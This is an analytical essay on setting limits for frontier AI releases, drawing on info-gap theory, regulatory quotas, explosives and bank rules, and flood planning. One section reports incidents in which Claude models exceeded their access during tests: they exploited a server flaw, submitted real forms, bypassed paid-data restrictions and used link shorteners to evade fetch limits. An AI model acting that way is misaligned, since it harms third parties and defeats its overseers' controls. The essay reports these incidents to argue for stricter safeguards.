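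Ben-Haim's most ambitious claim is that the more robust choice is often more likely to succeed, so people can make the choice with the better chance of success without knowing any probabilities. Ben-Haim proved this for problems with one unknown quantity, where increasing that quantity either always worsens the outcome or always improves it.

The release example meets those conditions if harm is proportional to use. With a minimum of −150, full release fails if the harm per full exposure is above 250, and the small release fails if it is above 1,600. Any harm that makes the small release fail also makes full release fail, so the small release is at least as likely to meet the minimum, whatever the probabilities are.

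Sniedovich's *Review # 30* (2011) responds that such theorems hold only because the problems are trivial. The limits of 250 and 1,600 don't depend on the estimate of 20. The small release would still have been more robust if the developer's estimate had been 2 or 200, so neither the estimate nor the nested sets affected the ranking. Sniedovich also quotes Lior Davidovitch's doctoral thesis from the Technion, which found that such theorems are likely to be "very rare" when there are several unknowns.

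The choice between preventing accidents and preventing misuse is an example. One plan fails if accidents do more than 100 units of harm, and the other fails if misuse does. Either plan could fail while the other succeeds, so judging which is more likely to succeed requires some idea of how likely each kind of harm is.

Ben-Haim also cites evidence that foraging animals and investors often behave as robust satisficers, and reasons that competition would have eliminated them if they chose badly. Even if that is correct, it is weak evidence about frontier AI. Animals and investors make similar choices many times and can learn or die out as a result, whereas a developer may release a model with a given dangerous ability only once.

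Sniedovich seems to have the stronger argument, but a trivial solution can still be useful. If one unknown dominates a release decision, the developer can list the harm at which each size of release would become unacceptable, then debate whether the true harm could be that high. In the example, the only question about full release is whether the harm could exceed 250. This approach doesn't require a best estimate, and it is probably the part of info-gap analysis most worth adopting in a preparedness policy.

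### Robust satisficing as a rule for choice

In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) ask whether robust satisficing is a rational rule. They examine it as part of robust decision making, in which analysts test candidate plans across many simulated futures to find where each fails. They set info-gap theory aside, and only some of their arguments apply to it.

They take the motive for the rule seriously. A policy that is best under the probabilities someone favors may be catastrophic under others that the evidence doesn't exclude. Common alternatives to the rule also seem to give too much weight to extreme opinions. Under a version of maximin that compares average outcomes, for example, the choice depends entirely on the most pessimistic set of probabilities, even if one plan does much better than its rivals under all the moderate ones.

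Their main worry is that robust satisficing may implicitly rely on probabilities. To say that one plan succeeds in more futures than another, an analyst has to count futures, and counting each one equally looks very much like giving each one the same probability. They describe a possible answer for cases where the analyst counts sets of probabilities, but find the objection harder to answer when the analyst counts possible states of the world.

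Info-gap users avoid this objection because they measure distance from an estimate instead of counting. But they face a closely related objection because they have to decide which errors are equally distant. In the example of the two safeguards, that decision changed the answer.

Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why anyone should settle for an option that is good enough when they could look for the one that is best under the widest range of assumptions. They answer with an analogy to voting, in which each plausible set of probabilities is a voter. Suppose 60% of voters favor combining a carbon tax with a subsidy, and 40% favor the tax alone. If the choice includes two versions of the combined policy, its supporters may split evenly, with 30% for each, and the tax wins with 40%. This can't happen if each voter approves every option that meets a fixed standard. A developer can divide "staged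 release" into as many variants as it likes, so a rule whose answer depends on how many it lists would be a poor guide.

The argument works only if the standard is absolute. Practitioners of robust decision making usually measure regret, the gap between a plan's result and the best result available in that future, so a new option can change what counts as acceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad think a fixed threshold also fits catastrophes better, because a runaway greenhouse effect would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it. This supports an absolute minimum such as −150 over one that depends on what competitors are doing.

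They stop short of endorsing the rule. Other voting methods that need no threshold might do even better. The techniques were also too new to have a record of success on long-term policy, so the case for them rested on intuition about how to choose. Their voting argument supports having a fixed minimum but doesn't establish how high it should be, and the decision in the release example depends on that number.

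### Applications to frontier AI

No published work appears to apply info-gap theory to a decision about a frontier model. The Technion's *Foundations and Philosophy*, a list of the theory's main conceptual works, includes no title on AI. Ben-Haim's survey of applications mentions a 2006 use in designing neural networks to diagnose technical faults, but that work concerned how to build a network rather than whether to release one. Mengesha cites work on robust decision making in connection with frontier AI policy, and *Rebooting AI Governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for using methods from the same family to govern AI. Evidence of how info-gap analysis performs in practice therefore has to come from other fields, such as water planning and port security.

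A first application wouldn't need new mathematics. When Anthropic reports that severe misalignment is "very unlikely", it could also report the factor by which its estimate would have to be too low to change its decision to deploy. If that factor were two, outside reviewers would know that the decision was close. If it were 1,000, they could focus on checking whether the model behind the estimate had the right form.

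## The case for fixed limits on exposure

With an info-gap analysis, a developer can list how much harm would make each size of release unacceptable. With fixed exposure limits, the developer works in the opposite direction. They first decide how much loss is tolerable, then judge the most harm the model could credibly do, and restrict the release so that even this harm stays within the limit. Within that limit, people are free to use the model and learn from it, because their mistakes should cause no more than the agreed loss.

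Fixed limits are attractive mainly because people who disagree about the odds of an AI catastrophe can still agree on them. For example, they might all accept that nobody should connect an untested model to a hospital's systems. A limit can also work against dangers that nobody has thought of. A model with no route to the internet can't attack a website, whatever the reason, whereas a capability threshold covers only the harms its drafters foresaw. Auditors can also check compliance more easily, since they can count accounts or inspect a network connection but can't inspect a probability. And a limit applies before anyone has test results, which would have helped when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test.

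### From a loss budget to a cap

The simplest version needs two numbers:

cap = loss budget ÷ largest credible harm at full exposure

Suppose the developer in the invented case can tolerate a loss of 150. A faulty model would do 1,000 of harm per period if everyone had it, but the developer doesn't know this figure, so it allows for 1,500. It caps the release at 150 ÷ 1,500, or a tenth of users, without using the chance of a fault. If the model is faulty, the release does 100 of harm in period one, which is less than the tolerable 150.

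The developer still has to choose a worst case, and calling one "credible" involves a judgement about likelihood. For a model that might help someone make a pathogen, a harm of 150,000 is conceivable, and planning for it would limit the release to one user in a thousand. A developer that leaves this harm out is judging it too unlikely to plan for. That judgement is less demanding than estimating a full probability distribution, because it requires only a cut-off. The effect of a mistake is also predictable. If the true worst case is 3,000 rather than 1,500, the loss is 300 under the cap, which is twice the budget, and 3,000 under a full release.

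The cap also depends on how quickly the developer can notice a fault and stop. The figure of 1,500 is for one period, so if a fault went unnoticed for three periods, the harm at full exposure could reach 4,500 and the cap would have to be a thirtieth of full exposure.

A cap that tight would defeat the purpose of learning inside it. In the invented case, a fault shows only if at least a tenth of users have the model:

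| Largest credible harm at full exposure | Cap with a budget of 150 | Would a fault show? |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 1,500 | 0.1 | Yes |
| 3,000 | 0.05 | No |
| 150,000 | 0.001 | No |

With a worst case of 1,500, a first period without incident proves that the model is sound. The largest credible harm then falls to zero, so the same rule allows full release. With a worst case of 3,000, the developer could stay at 5% of users indefinitely and learn nothing. It would have to look for the fault another way, such as laboratory testing, or persuade whoever sets the budget to double it. "Cap the loss, then learn" is therefore good advice only when the budget allows a release large enough to be informative.

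### When the developer knows more than the regulator

A regulator usually can't see what a developer is learning about its own technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, ask which rule gives such a regulator the best guaranteed result. In their model, the technology is either beneficial or harmful. The developer can raise the technology's level, which could mean larger training runs or wider deployment, but can't lower it again. The developer may learn along the way whether the technology is harmful, but the regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, how fast, or whether it will learn anything. Given the same belief about the danger, the developer wants to go at least as far as the regulator does, perhaps because other people bear part of the harm.

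The regulator can charge the developer based on the level of development it reaches, but not on whether the technology proves harmful, since the harm may appear decades later or exceed what the developer can pay. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator does best with a fixed fee for taking part, no tax on each further level, and a quota beyond which development must stop.

The fee equals what the developer would expect to gain by going all the way to the quota without learning anything. Information can only help the developer, so it will be willing to pay the fee no matter what it expects to learn. After paying, it faces no further charge that might distort its decision about when to stop. If bad news makes it stop early, the regulator would have wanted it to stop too.

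Good news is the harder case. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a developer weakly optimistic if it is confident enough to continue when the regulator, with the same belief, would stop. The regulator wants to halt these developers and let strongly optimistic ones continue, but it can't design a schedule of charges that reliably separates the two groups, so it needs the quota.

An example adapted from one of theirs shows why a tax isn't enough. Suppose a technology has a 60% chance of being beneficial. At level *l*, the developer gains *l* if the technology is beneficial and loses *l* if it is harmful. Society also gains *l* if the technology is beneficial, but loses *l* + *l*²/100 if it is harmful, because damage grows faster than scale. The developer expects to gain 0.2 from each further level, so without regulation it keeps raising the level. At level 1,000, society's expected loss is 3,800.

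A tax of 0.3 per level makes continuing unprofitable for the developer at first, but an early signal can reverse that. Suppose the signal either reveals the harm or raises the developer's confidence that the technology is beneficial to 70%. After the encouraging signal, the developer expects to gain 0.4 per level before paying the 0.3 tax, so again it never stops. Society's expected loss at level 1,000 is 2,300, even counting the tax revenue, and grows without bound after that. A higher tax fails after a slightly more encouraging signal, and a tax above 1 blocks the technology even when the developer is certain that it is beneficial.

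The worst case for the regulator is learning in which bad news arrives rarely. Each period without a disaster raises the developer's confidence just enough for it to continue. Koh and Sanguanmoo think this is realistic for dangers that arrive as large, sudden events, such as pandemics and market crashes. A tax that rises steeply enough would also protect the regulator, and they treat the hard quota as the extreme form of such a tax.

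In the example, the best quota is 50 and the fee is 10. This guarantees the regulator an average result of at least 10, all of it from the fee, whatever the developer learns. A regulator that cared very little about revenue would set the quota close to 25.

However, these quotas assume that the regulator starts with a probability of 60%, and modest disagreements about that figure lead to very different quotas. At 50% the best quota is zero, at 70% it is about 133, and at 80% it is 300. A cap based on a loss budget avoids this problem by using a worst case instead of an initial probability.

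If the regulator also learns, it should adjust the quota as its belief changes, like the adaptive speed limit in Koh and Sanguanmoo's later work. The regulator may also raise the quota because the information it expects to gain is worth the extra risk. It should adjust the quota only on its own belief, since a developer asking for a higher quota might be only weakly optimistic. A regulator with independent expertise can therefore be more permissive when the evidence is good. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare their rule to a regulatory sandbox, in which firms test new products under relaxed rules but within set boundaries. By 2020, regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had set up sandboxes for financial technology.

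### Explosives and the distance rule

Military explosives storage is probably the clearest working example of a limit that doesn't depend on the odds. In 1926, lightning set off a naval ammunition depot at Lake Denmark, New Jersey, and Congress responded by creating a permanent explosives safety board. Under the US Defense Department's explosives safety standard, DoD 6055.09, the amount of explosive in a store determines how far it must be from other things:

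distance in feet = K × cube root of the explosive weight in pounds

The factor K depends on what needs protecting. K is 40 for houses near a store of 30,000 to 100,000 pounds of explosive that could all detonate at once. A store of 64,000 pounds therefore has to be at least 1,600 feet from the nearest house. If someone builds a house 1,300 feet away, the base can keep only about 34,000 pounds there.

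The rule assumes that the whole store explodes, so a base with an excellent safety record has to keep the same distance as a careless one. The standard also permits some loss, since houses at the required distance may still suffer broken windows and minor structural damage. Engineers can calculate the worst case because they know how blast weakens with distance. Nobody has a comparable formula for a frontier model, so an AI developer would have to choose its worst case with much less evidence.

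Some bases can't meet the distances, so the department later added a probabilistic method for them, set out in the safety board's Technical Paper 14. The method multiplies the yearly chance of an explosion by the chance that an explosion would kill a given person and by the share of the time that person is present. For a member of the public, the result should be no more than one in a million per year. This lets a base count it in a store's favor that people rarely go near it or that it is unlikely to explode. But the method relies on accident records for similar activities, which AI regulators mostly lack. It makes sense for them to adopt the two methods in the same order as the department, starting with a fixed limit and allowing exceptions based on probability once there is a record to support them.

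### The bank leverage ratio

Banks have tried both approaches too. A bank's capital is the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The leverage ratio is capital divided by total assets, with every asset counted equally. A 3% minimum means a bank can hold assets worth up to about 33 times its capital. Under risk-weighted rules, the bank first multiplies each asset by a weight meant to reflect its riskiness, so a safe government bond requires little or no capital and a business loan requires much more.

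Regulators around the world turned to risk weights after the 1988 Basel Accord, an international agreement. *Epilogue*, a chapter on the history of bank capital rules, reports that the unweighted ratio then disappeared from public discussion until the 2008 financial crisis. The first accord had five risk weights. Later versions let banks use their own models, and *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012) reports that the number of calculations for a large bank had grown from single figures to several million.

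The weights gave banks a way to reduce the capital they needed. Average risk weights at a sample of international banks fell from just over 70% in 1994 to about 40% in 2011, according to a chart by Haldane reproduced by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. If a bank needs capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted assets, that decline cuts its required capital from about 5.6% of total assets to about 3.2%. Some of the decline may reflect safer lending, but the 2008 financial crisis makes it hard to believe that all of it did.

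Haldane and Madouros, both at the Bank of England, tested whether risk-weighted capital or the leverage ratio had better predicted which banks would get into trouble in the financial crisis. They took about 100 banks with more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006, of which 37 later failed or needed government intervention. Before the crisis, those 37 banks' risk-weighted capital was not significantly different from the survivors', but their leverage ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

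The result reversed for 8,500 mostly small US banks, 442 of which failed. Risk-weighted capital predicted failure, but the leverage ratio did not do so reliably. Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations. Risk weights may work better for simple banks whose risks are easier to measure. Alternatively, the leverage ratio may have become less informative because US banks already had to meet one, which could have encouraged them to hold riskier assets. The second explanation is worrying for anyone proposing a new cap, because it suggests that an unweighted measure may predict danger well only until it becomes a binding limit.

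Haldane and Madouros's case for simple rules also rests on how little data regulators have. When they estimated a five-indicator model of bank failure from data on only 100 US banks, it predicted other banks' failures worse than any one of its indicators did, and worse than assuming the same chance of failure for every bank. With 1,000 banks, the model predicted better than that assumption but still worse than a single measure of how much cash and similar assets a bank held. There are far fewer than 100 comparable frontier AI releases to learn from. This favors a simple rule over an elaborate risk model, though it doesn't settle where the limit should be. The international minimum ratio of capital to assets was 3%, but Haldane and Madouros calculated that the largest banks would have needed more than 7% to guard against failure in the 2008 financial crisis.

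### Packing more danger into each unit

The main objection to a flat cap is that it rewards people for making each permitted unit more dangerous. The Clearing House, a trade association for large banks, complained in American Banker that the leverage ratio treats central bank deposits and credit card loans as equally risky. A bank that needs the same capital for both has a reason to prefer the loans, which are riskier and more profitable.

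An AI developer limited to a tenth of users could respond in the same way by giving each user a more powerful service. Suppose it replaces a chatbot with agents that work day and night, tripling the largest credible harm from 1,500 to 4,500. The release is still within the cap, but it could now cause harm of 450, three times the budget.

In response to the objection, Haldane and Madouros recommend putting the two bank rules on a more equal footing. Suppose a bank needs capital of at least 3% of its total assets and 8% of its risk-weighted assets. With $100 of assets and an average risk weight of 25%, it needs $3 under the first rule and only $2 under the second. It can move into riskier assets without more capital until its average weight reaches 37.5%, where both rules require $3. Beyond that point, a higher average weight requires more capital. The weighted rule therefore limits how much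 risk a bank can take with a given amount of capital, while the flat rule still protects against risk weights that are too low.

The equivalent for AI would be a flat cap on the number of users and a rule that tightens access as the model becomes more capable. That rule could rely on capability thresholds, even though they are imprecise, because the flat cap would limit the damage if the tests missed something.

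The explosives standard limits explosive weight, adjusted for how powerful the material is compared with TNT, rather than the number of crates, so packing more explosive into each crate doesn't get around the limit. AI regulators would similarly want a unit that reflects what a model can do, but they would first have to agree on one.

### What a developer could cap

No single count fully measures exposure, so a policy would probably need several limits. A cap on training compute is a different kind of limit, since it restricts what a developer can build.

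| What to cap | How to measure it | What the measurement can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Count accounts and check identities | One account may serve a whole company or a reseller's customers |
| Running copies | Use the host's server records | Copies differ in speed and in how much they can do |
| Tools and network access | Inspect permissions and try to connect from inside | Wrong settings, and indirect routes through permitted tools |
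| Duration | Put a time limit on each task or trial | Harm may continue after the model stops |
| Access to weights | Log which people and machines can read the files | Theft, and every copy made after publication |

Users are easy to count, but their number may be a poor measure of danger. A thousand students asking for help with essays are less worrying than one customer running a thousand agents. The number of running copies is a better measure of how much work the model can do, and a developer that hosts the model should know it almost exactly. A regulator could also weight copies by how independently they can act. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, use a scale from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or alter its own deployment. They use the scale to help assign systems to access tiers, but a regulator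 could just as well use it to set how many copies may run. Weighting would require some of the judgement that a flat cap avoids.

Time limits are the easiest to measure, but it matters when the measurement is taken. Banks can report their leverage ratio as of the end of each quarter, and Digital Finance Analytics' *BIS Accuses Banks Of "Window Dressing" Capital Ratios* reproduces a warning from the Basel Committee, the international body behind the accords, that banks may temporarily shrink their activity around those dates. An AI developer whose running copies were counted on the last day of each month could similarly run fewer copies around that day, which continuous records would prevent.

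All these limits depend on the developer controlling the weights, because it can't enforce them on a downloaded copy. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a large open model for less than $200 of computing. Publishing the weights therefore amounts to full exposure with no time limit. A policy that caps any other measure would have to forbid publication while the cap is in force.

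### Anthropic's suspension of internet access

Even a cap on network access has to be verified, though it looks like the easiest on the list to set because a model is either connected or it isn't. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models, including Claude Mythos 5, had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but nobody had made sure that this was true. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

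Finding out how often the limit had failed also took a lot of work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found no further cases as serious as those four. Trying to reach an outside address from inside the test environment before each run would have taken much less work.

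In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access while testing its hacking skills on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. Internet access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time, but no longer is. A model practising cyberattacks could do less damage without a connection, and this was clear without predicting that about one run in five would have such effects.

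Fortune (2026) reported that by early September, Anthropic had cut off most outbound internet traffic and built a system to block attempts to escape a test environment. OpenAI had added a time limit through new monitoring tools, which are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and to pause the activity automatically if staff can't resolve the alert in that time. The pause doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of the danger, but the limit applies only if the tools detect the activity.

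On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, some on US government websites. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact but still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) and Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) covered the suspension.

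The suspension is close to a fixed exposure limit, since it covers every internal evaluation, however safe a particular test seems. The link-shortening case is a good argument for making it total, because a complete cut-off is simpler to build and check than a filter that has to anticipate every indirect route. But Anthropic imposed the suspension only after a series of incidents, and the case for fixed limits is that they should be in place before the first one. The suspension also covers only evaluations, while some of the October cases came from the company's ordinary internal use of Claude.

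The drawback is that Anthropic can no longer use those evaluations to observe how its models behave on the live web, where they misused real forms and servers. Simulated websites can replace some of that evidence, but a model that recognises a simulation may behave better than it would on a real site. Anthropic could restore access in small steps, starting with sites whose owners have agreed to take part and a fixed limit on the number of requests a model can send.

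## How these methods have fared in infrastructure

Engineers choose the size of a bridge, reservoir or flood barrier decades before anyone knows how much use it will get, so they have already tried most of these methods. Some of their experience is stronger evidence than the rest. A calculation of the value of flexibility is right only if its assumptions hold, and a government's adoption of a flexible plan shows only that officials can agree on one. The best evidence comes from options that somebody paid for and later used, but there are few of those.

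### The Lisbon bridge

Lisbon's 25 de Abril bridge opened in 1966 with four lanes of road. The Portuguese government had spent considerably more on steel, construction and access so that a railway could be added underneath. In *Real Options by Spreadsheet*, de Neufville, Scholtes and Wang (2006) use the bridge as an example of a real option. Engineers put two tracks inside the bridge's truss in the late 1990s, and trains began crossing in 1999. The rail operator, Fertagus, carried about 27 million passengers in 2023, according to The Portugal News (2024).

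The government could instead have built the railway in 1966, or left it out and paid for a separate crossing later. Waiting let the later designers connect the tracks efficiently to an urban rail system that came long after the bridge. But adding the railway was a major project. The bridge needed reinforcement, including a second set of main cables, which workers spun while traffic kept running, according to *Tagus River Bridge*. The engineers also widened the road to six lanes, which nobody had planned in 1966.

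Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the extra cost in 1966 with the saving in the 1990s. The bridge is therefore good evidence that an option can last and prove useful, but weaker evidence that this one was a good investment. At a discount rate of 5%, each million spent in 1966 had to save five million in 1999 to break even. The example is also subject to selection bias, since few textbooks mention bridges with costly provision for a railway that was never built.

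This option lasted 33 years because the strength was built into the steel, whereas a developer's right to withdraw a model becomes harder to exercise as customers come to depend on the model.

### A parking garage and a satellite network

The car parks at Bluewater, a shopping centre in England, have columns strong enough to support extra levels. De Neufville and colleagues based a model on them to work out what such columns are worth. In the model, each level holds 200 cars, and drivers want 750 spaces on opening day and another 750 each decade. A designer who trusts that forecast would build six levels and expect a profit of $6.24 million, after discounting future income.

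The model then varies demand by up to 50% above or below the forecast. Over 2,000 simulated futures, the six-level garage makes only $2.87 million on average. The owner loses money when demand is low but can't earn more when it is high, because the garage is already full. A five-level garage makes slightly more, at $2.94 million.

The flexible design has four levels and stronger columns, and the owner adds a level whenever demand has exceeded capacity for two years in a row. The columns add 5% to the initial construction cost, or about $0.7 million. Average profit rises to $5.12 million, and the loss in a very bad case falls from $24.7 million to $12.6 million. The columns would pay for themselves even if their benefit were only a quarter as large as the model predicts.

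The owner doesn't have to forecast when to expand, because a full garage is easy to observe. But the decision to buy the columns still depends on a probability distribution for demand, and the one used in the model was assumed. The two-year trigger also works because expanding late only costs the owner some parking fees, whereas a developer who takes two years to respond to a dangerous AI model could do a great deal of harm.

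The garage example is a calculation, but owners have used similar options in real buildings. The Health Care Service Corporation, an insurer, designed its Chicago headquarters so that it could grow to almost twice its initial height, and later added the extra floors.

Iridium, a satellite phone company, built enough capacity at the outset to meet all the demand it had forecast. Its network of 66 satellites cost about $5 billion. It began service in November 1998 and filed for bankruptcy the following August, with far fewer customers than expected. De Weck, de Neufville and Chaize (2004) modelled an alternative, which Chaize (2003) had explored in a master's thesis, in which a company would start with a small network, then launch more satellites and move the existing ones as demand grew. The satellites would need extra fuel to change orbits. De Neufville and colleagues report that building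 in stages could improve the economics by about 30%.

That figure comes from a simulation, and no one can rerun Iridium's history to check it. Staging would have reduced the company's losses, but it wouldn't have attracted more customers. It might have deterred some, since a small network gives worse service. Science Trends' *A New Cost-Effective Deployment Strategy For Satellite Constellations* makes this objection and adds that demand is concentrated in places such as Europe and the United States, so a thin global network serves the most profitable customers badly.

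SpaceX has since shown that customers will sometimes accept a weak early version of a service. In October 2020 it opened a public trial of its Starlink internet service, called "Better Than Nothing Beta", with roughly 900 of a planned 12,000 satellites in orbit. Many of the first customers lived in rural areas with poor alternatives. A company whose customers can easily switch to a competitor is less able to start small.

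### Australia's desalination plants

During a long drought in the 2000s, Australian state governments ordered six large desalination plants. Rain then refilled many of the reservoirs.

| Plant | Opened | Capacity as a share of local demand | Cost (A$ million) | Status in May 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perth, first plant | 2006 | 18% | 387 | In use |
| Gold Coast | 2009 | 25% | 1,200 | Standby |
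| Sydney | 2010 | 18% | 1,890 | Standby |
| Melbourne | 2012 | 43% | 3,500 | Standby |
| Adelaide | 2012 | 80% | 1,830 | Standby planned for 2015 |
| Perth, second plant | 2012 | 40% | 1,400 | Expanding |

The plants on standby, or heading for it, account for about A$8.4 billion of the A$10.2 billion total. Lack of use alone doesn't make them a waste, just as fire insurance isn't a waste if the house never burns down. A better test is whether the cities could have had the same security for less money. The Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, thought some of them could. Its report *Australia's urban water sector* (2011) estimated that inefficient investment in new supplies for Melbourne and Perth could cost up to A$4.2 billion over 20 years. That estimate isn't simply the cost of idle equipment, since Perth kept using its plants.

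Waiting had costs too. The Commission estimated that water restrictions had probably cost the country more than A$1 billion a year in lost consumption alone. Eco-Business' *Desalination timetable lashed by productivity chief* reported that delaying Sydney's plant could have saved a similar amount. A government weighing that saving against the cost of restrictions would have needed some idea of how long the drought would last.

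A city can shorten the wait by buying land, getting approvals and finishing the design in advance, then building only if its reservoirs fall to a set level. That level is roughly

trigger level = lowest safe level + fall per month in a severe drought × months to build

Suppose a city must keep its reservoirs above 10% of capacity, they are falling by one percentage point a month, and a new water source takes 30 months to build. The city should start building when the reservoirs reach 40%. If it also had to spend 12 months on design and approvals, it would have to start at 52%. Finishing that work in advance therefore lets the city wait another year for rain before it commits to construction. It still has to forecast how fast its reservoirs could fall, but not when the drought will end.

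Sydney adopted a plan of this kind in 2006, with a trigger of about 30% dam storage. In early 2007, weeks before an election, the state government decided to build the desalination plant while the dams were still above that level. Heavy rain followed within months. In its draft report, the Productivity Commission suggested that the government had adopted a real-options approach and then abandoned it because of the election. A submission to the inquiry disputed this account and defended the plant as part of an adaptive policy.

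The government may have had a case for not waiting. On the invented figures above, a city that waited for 30% would run its reservoirs dry just as the plant opened. But if 30% was too low, the government should have said so when it chose the trigger. Melbourne Water told the inquiry, with reservations, that real options had "considerable appeal". Sydney's experience suggests that the harder part is getting politicians to wait once voters are worried. Frontier developers, by contrast, have a commercial reason to act on a safety trigger too late.

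### Thames Estuary 2100

London's flood plan, Thames Estuary 2100, has a longer record of using triggers. It covers about 1.4 million people who live behind walls, embankments and the Thames Barrier, a row of gates that operators close against storm tides. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the plan with its partners in 2012. They chose triggers over raising all the defences at once to cope with the highest plausible sea level.

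The plan was one of the first to use adaptive pathways. Planners list the actions they could take, estimate the conditions in which each would stop being good enough, and map the possible sequences as branching routes. They then monitor what happens and choose each branch only when they have to. The latest safe time to choose is

decision date = date when current defences stop being good enough − time to plan and build the next ones

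The Environment Agency reviews the indicators for its Thames Estuary 2100 plan every five years and updates the plan every ten, as its *Taking an adaptive approach* explains. Its first ten-year monitoring review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), covers ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the walls and the number of people at risk. The agency intends to keep the planned height of each set of walls and change only the dates, so an error in the sea-level forecast affects only when it builds them.

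The agency doesn't seem to publish a separate price for this flexibility. It includes the monitoring, the upkeep of old walls and the land that has to stay free for new ones. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* sets out how the dates have moved:

| Action | Deadline in 2012 | Deadline in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
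| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide how to replace or upgrade the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the replacement or upgrade working | 2070 | 2070 |

In 2012, the agency favoured either upgrading the barrier where it stands or building a new one at Long Reach, further downstream. By 2023 the costs and benefits of the options had become more similar, so it kept all of them open, including flood storage and a barrier at Tilbury. If it had committed to Long Reach in 2012, changing course would have been harder.

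The plan's clearest trigger is a limit of 50 barrier closures a year on average. More than that would wear out the gates and leave too little time for maintenance. But the number of closures varies too much from year to year to give much warning. Most years up to mid-2020 had five or fewer, while 2013–14 had 50. The 2021 review found no statistically significant increase.

The agency brought the deadline for raising the upstream walls forward by 15 years because of a forecast. *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, by Brand and Haigh, describes the program that produced it. The program simulates many possible futures for sea level, tidal cycles, storm surges and river flow, and counts the closures in each. If the agency had waited until closures averaged 50 a year, it would have had no time left to raise the walls. The agency allows 10 to 15 years just to plan the downstream work.

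London's trigger depends on predicting when it will occur. The prediction is fairly good, because tide gauges have recorded water levels in the estuary for over a century and the physics is well understood. A frontier AI developer using the same method would have to predict from a much shorter record.

### Whether London acted in time

The agency gave itself 27 years' notice for the upstream walls, which should be enough. It also completed a ten-year programme of repairs and replacements in March 2025.

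The outlook for the barrier is more worrying. The 2021 review concluded that the 2070 deadline for replacing or upgrading it was unlikely to change. In August 2026, The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that senior agency officials now thought a replacement might be needed between 2050 and 2060, because operators were closing the gates more often than expected. A new barrier could take 30 years to build.

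If London needs a new barrier by 2060 and delivering it takes 30 years, the government has to decide by 2030. If London needs it by 2050, the government should have decided by 2020. A decision at the official deadline of 2040 would deliver the barrier in 2070, between 10 and 20 years late. The agency has monitored the estuary carefully, but it may still have missed the decision date for its most important structure.

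The agency could gain time by closing the barrier less often. An expert quoted in *Before the flood* was fairly confident that the barrier could last until 2050 or 2060 if the agency stopped using it against river flooding, improved its tide forecasts and eventually raised London's walls. But *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, by Rosanes, reports doubts inside the agency that the upstream work is feasible, because so many landowners have to take part. The agency maintains only 12% of the fixed defences in the estuary. An 1879 law lets it maintain neglected defences in London and bill the owners, but it has no express power to compel repairs further out.

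Funding is another gap. Rosanes reports that a replacement could cost at least £20 billion, compared with earlier public estimates of £6 billion to £9 billion, and that nobody has settled how to pay for it. A trigger is supposed to oblige someone to act, but it does little if that person lacks the money or authority. An AI policy would have the same problem if its trigger relied on a safety team that could detect a dangerous model but not stop its release.

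The Netherlands has dealt with this better. Its Delta Programme, a national plan for flood protection and fresh water, also uses adaptive pathways, but has a commissioner and a dedicated fund established in law. The government reviews its main decisions every six years. Much of the coastal protection consists of sand that ships deposit along the shore, and the government can adjust the amount as the sea rises. This is a cheaper way to stay flexible than building a barrier that takes decades to complete.

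The Dutch have also relied on forecasts. After research in the late 2010s suggested that Antarctic ice could melt much faster than planners had assumed, the government started a research programme on sea-level rise without waiting for tide gauges to show the faster rise. The Delta Programme has influenced plans and budgets for over a decade, but most of the large choices it keeps open have not yet been made, so its success on those remains unproven.

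### Slow seas and fast models

Sea level in the Thames rose by about 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018, which is less than two centimetres between five-year reviews. Even the upper end of a recent projection for Britain, 0.6 metres by 2100 according to Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026), would be about four centimetres per review. At these rates, if the agency skipped a review, it could usually catch up at the next one.

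On a five-year cycle, OpenAI would have had no review between publishing its Critical cyber threshold and finding that Astra met it. AI policy can instead borrow the relation between the Thames review interval and the time needed to respond. The agency checks its indicators every five years, and building can take up to 30, so the interval is one-sixth of the longest build time. A developer who needs six months to build a safeguard would have to check every month to match that ratio.

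Even though change was slow, the agency was surprised. The sea it monitored behaved roughly as it expected, but the barrier seems to be wearing out sooner than expected. The 2021 review had already found other defences deteriorating, with 97.5% in their target condition, down from 98.6% five years earlier. A developer could make a similar mistake by tracking a model's abilities closely while its filters and monitoring fell behind.

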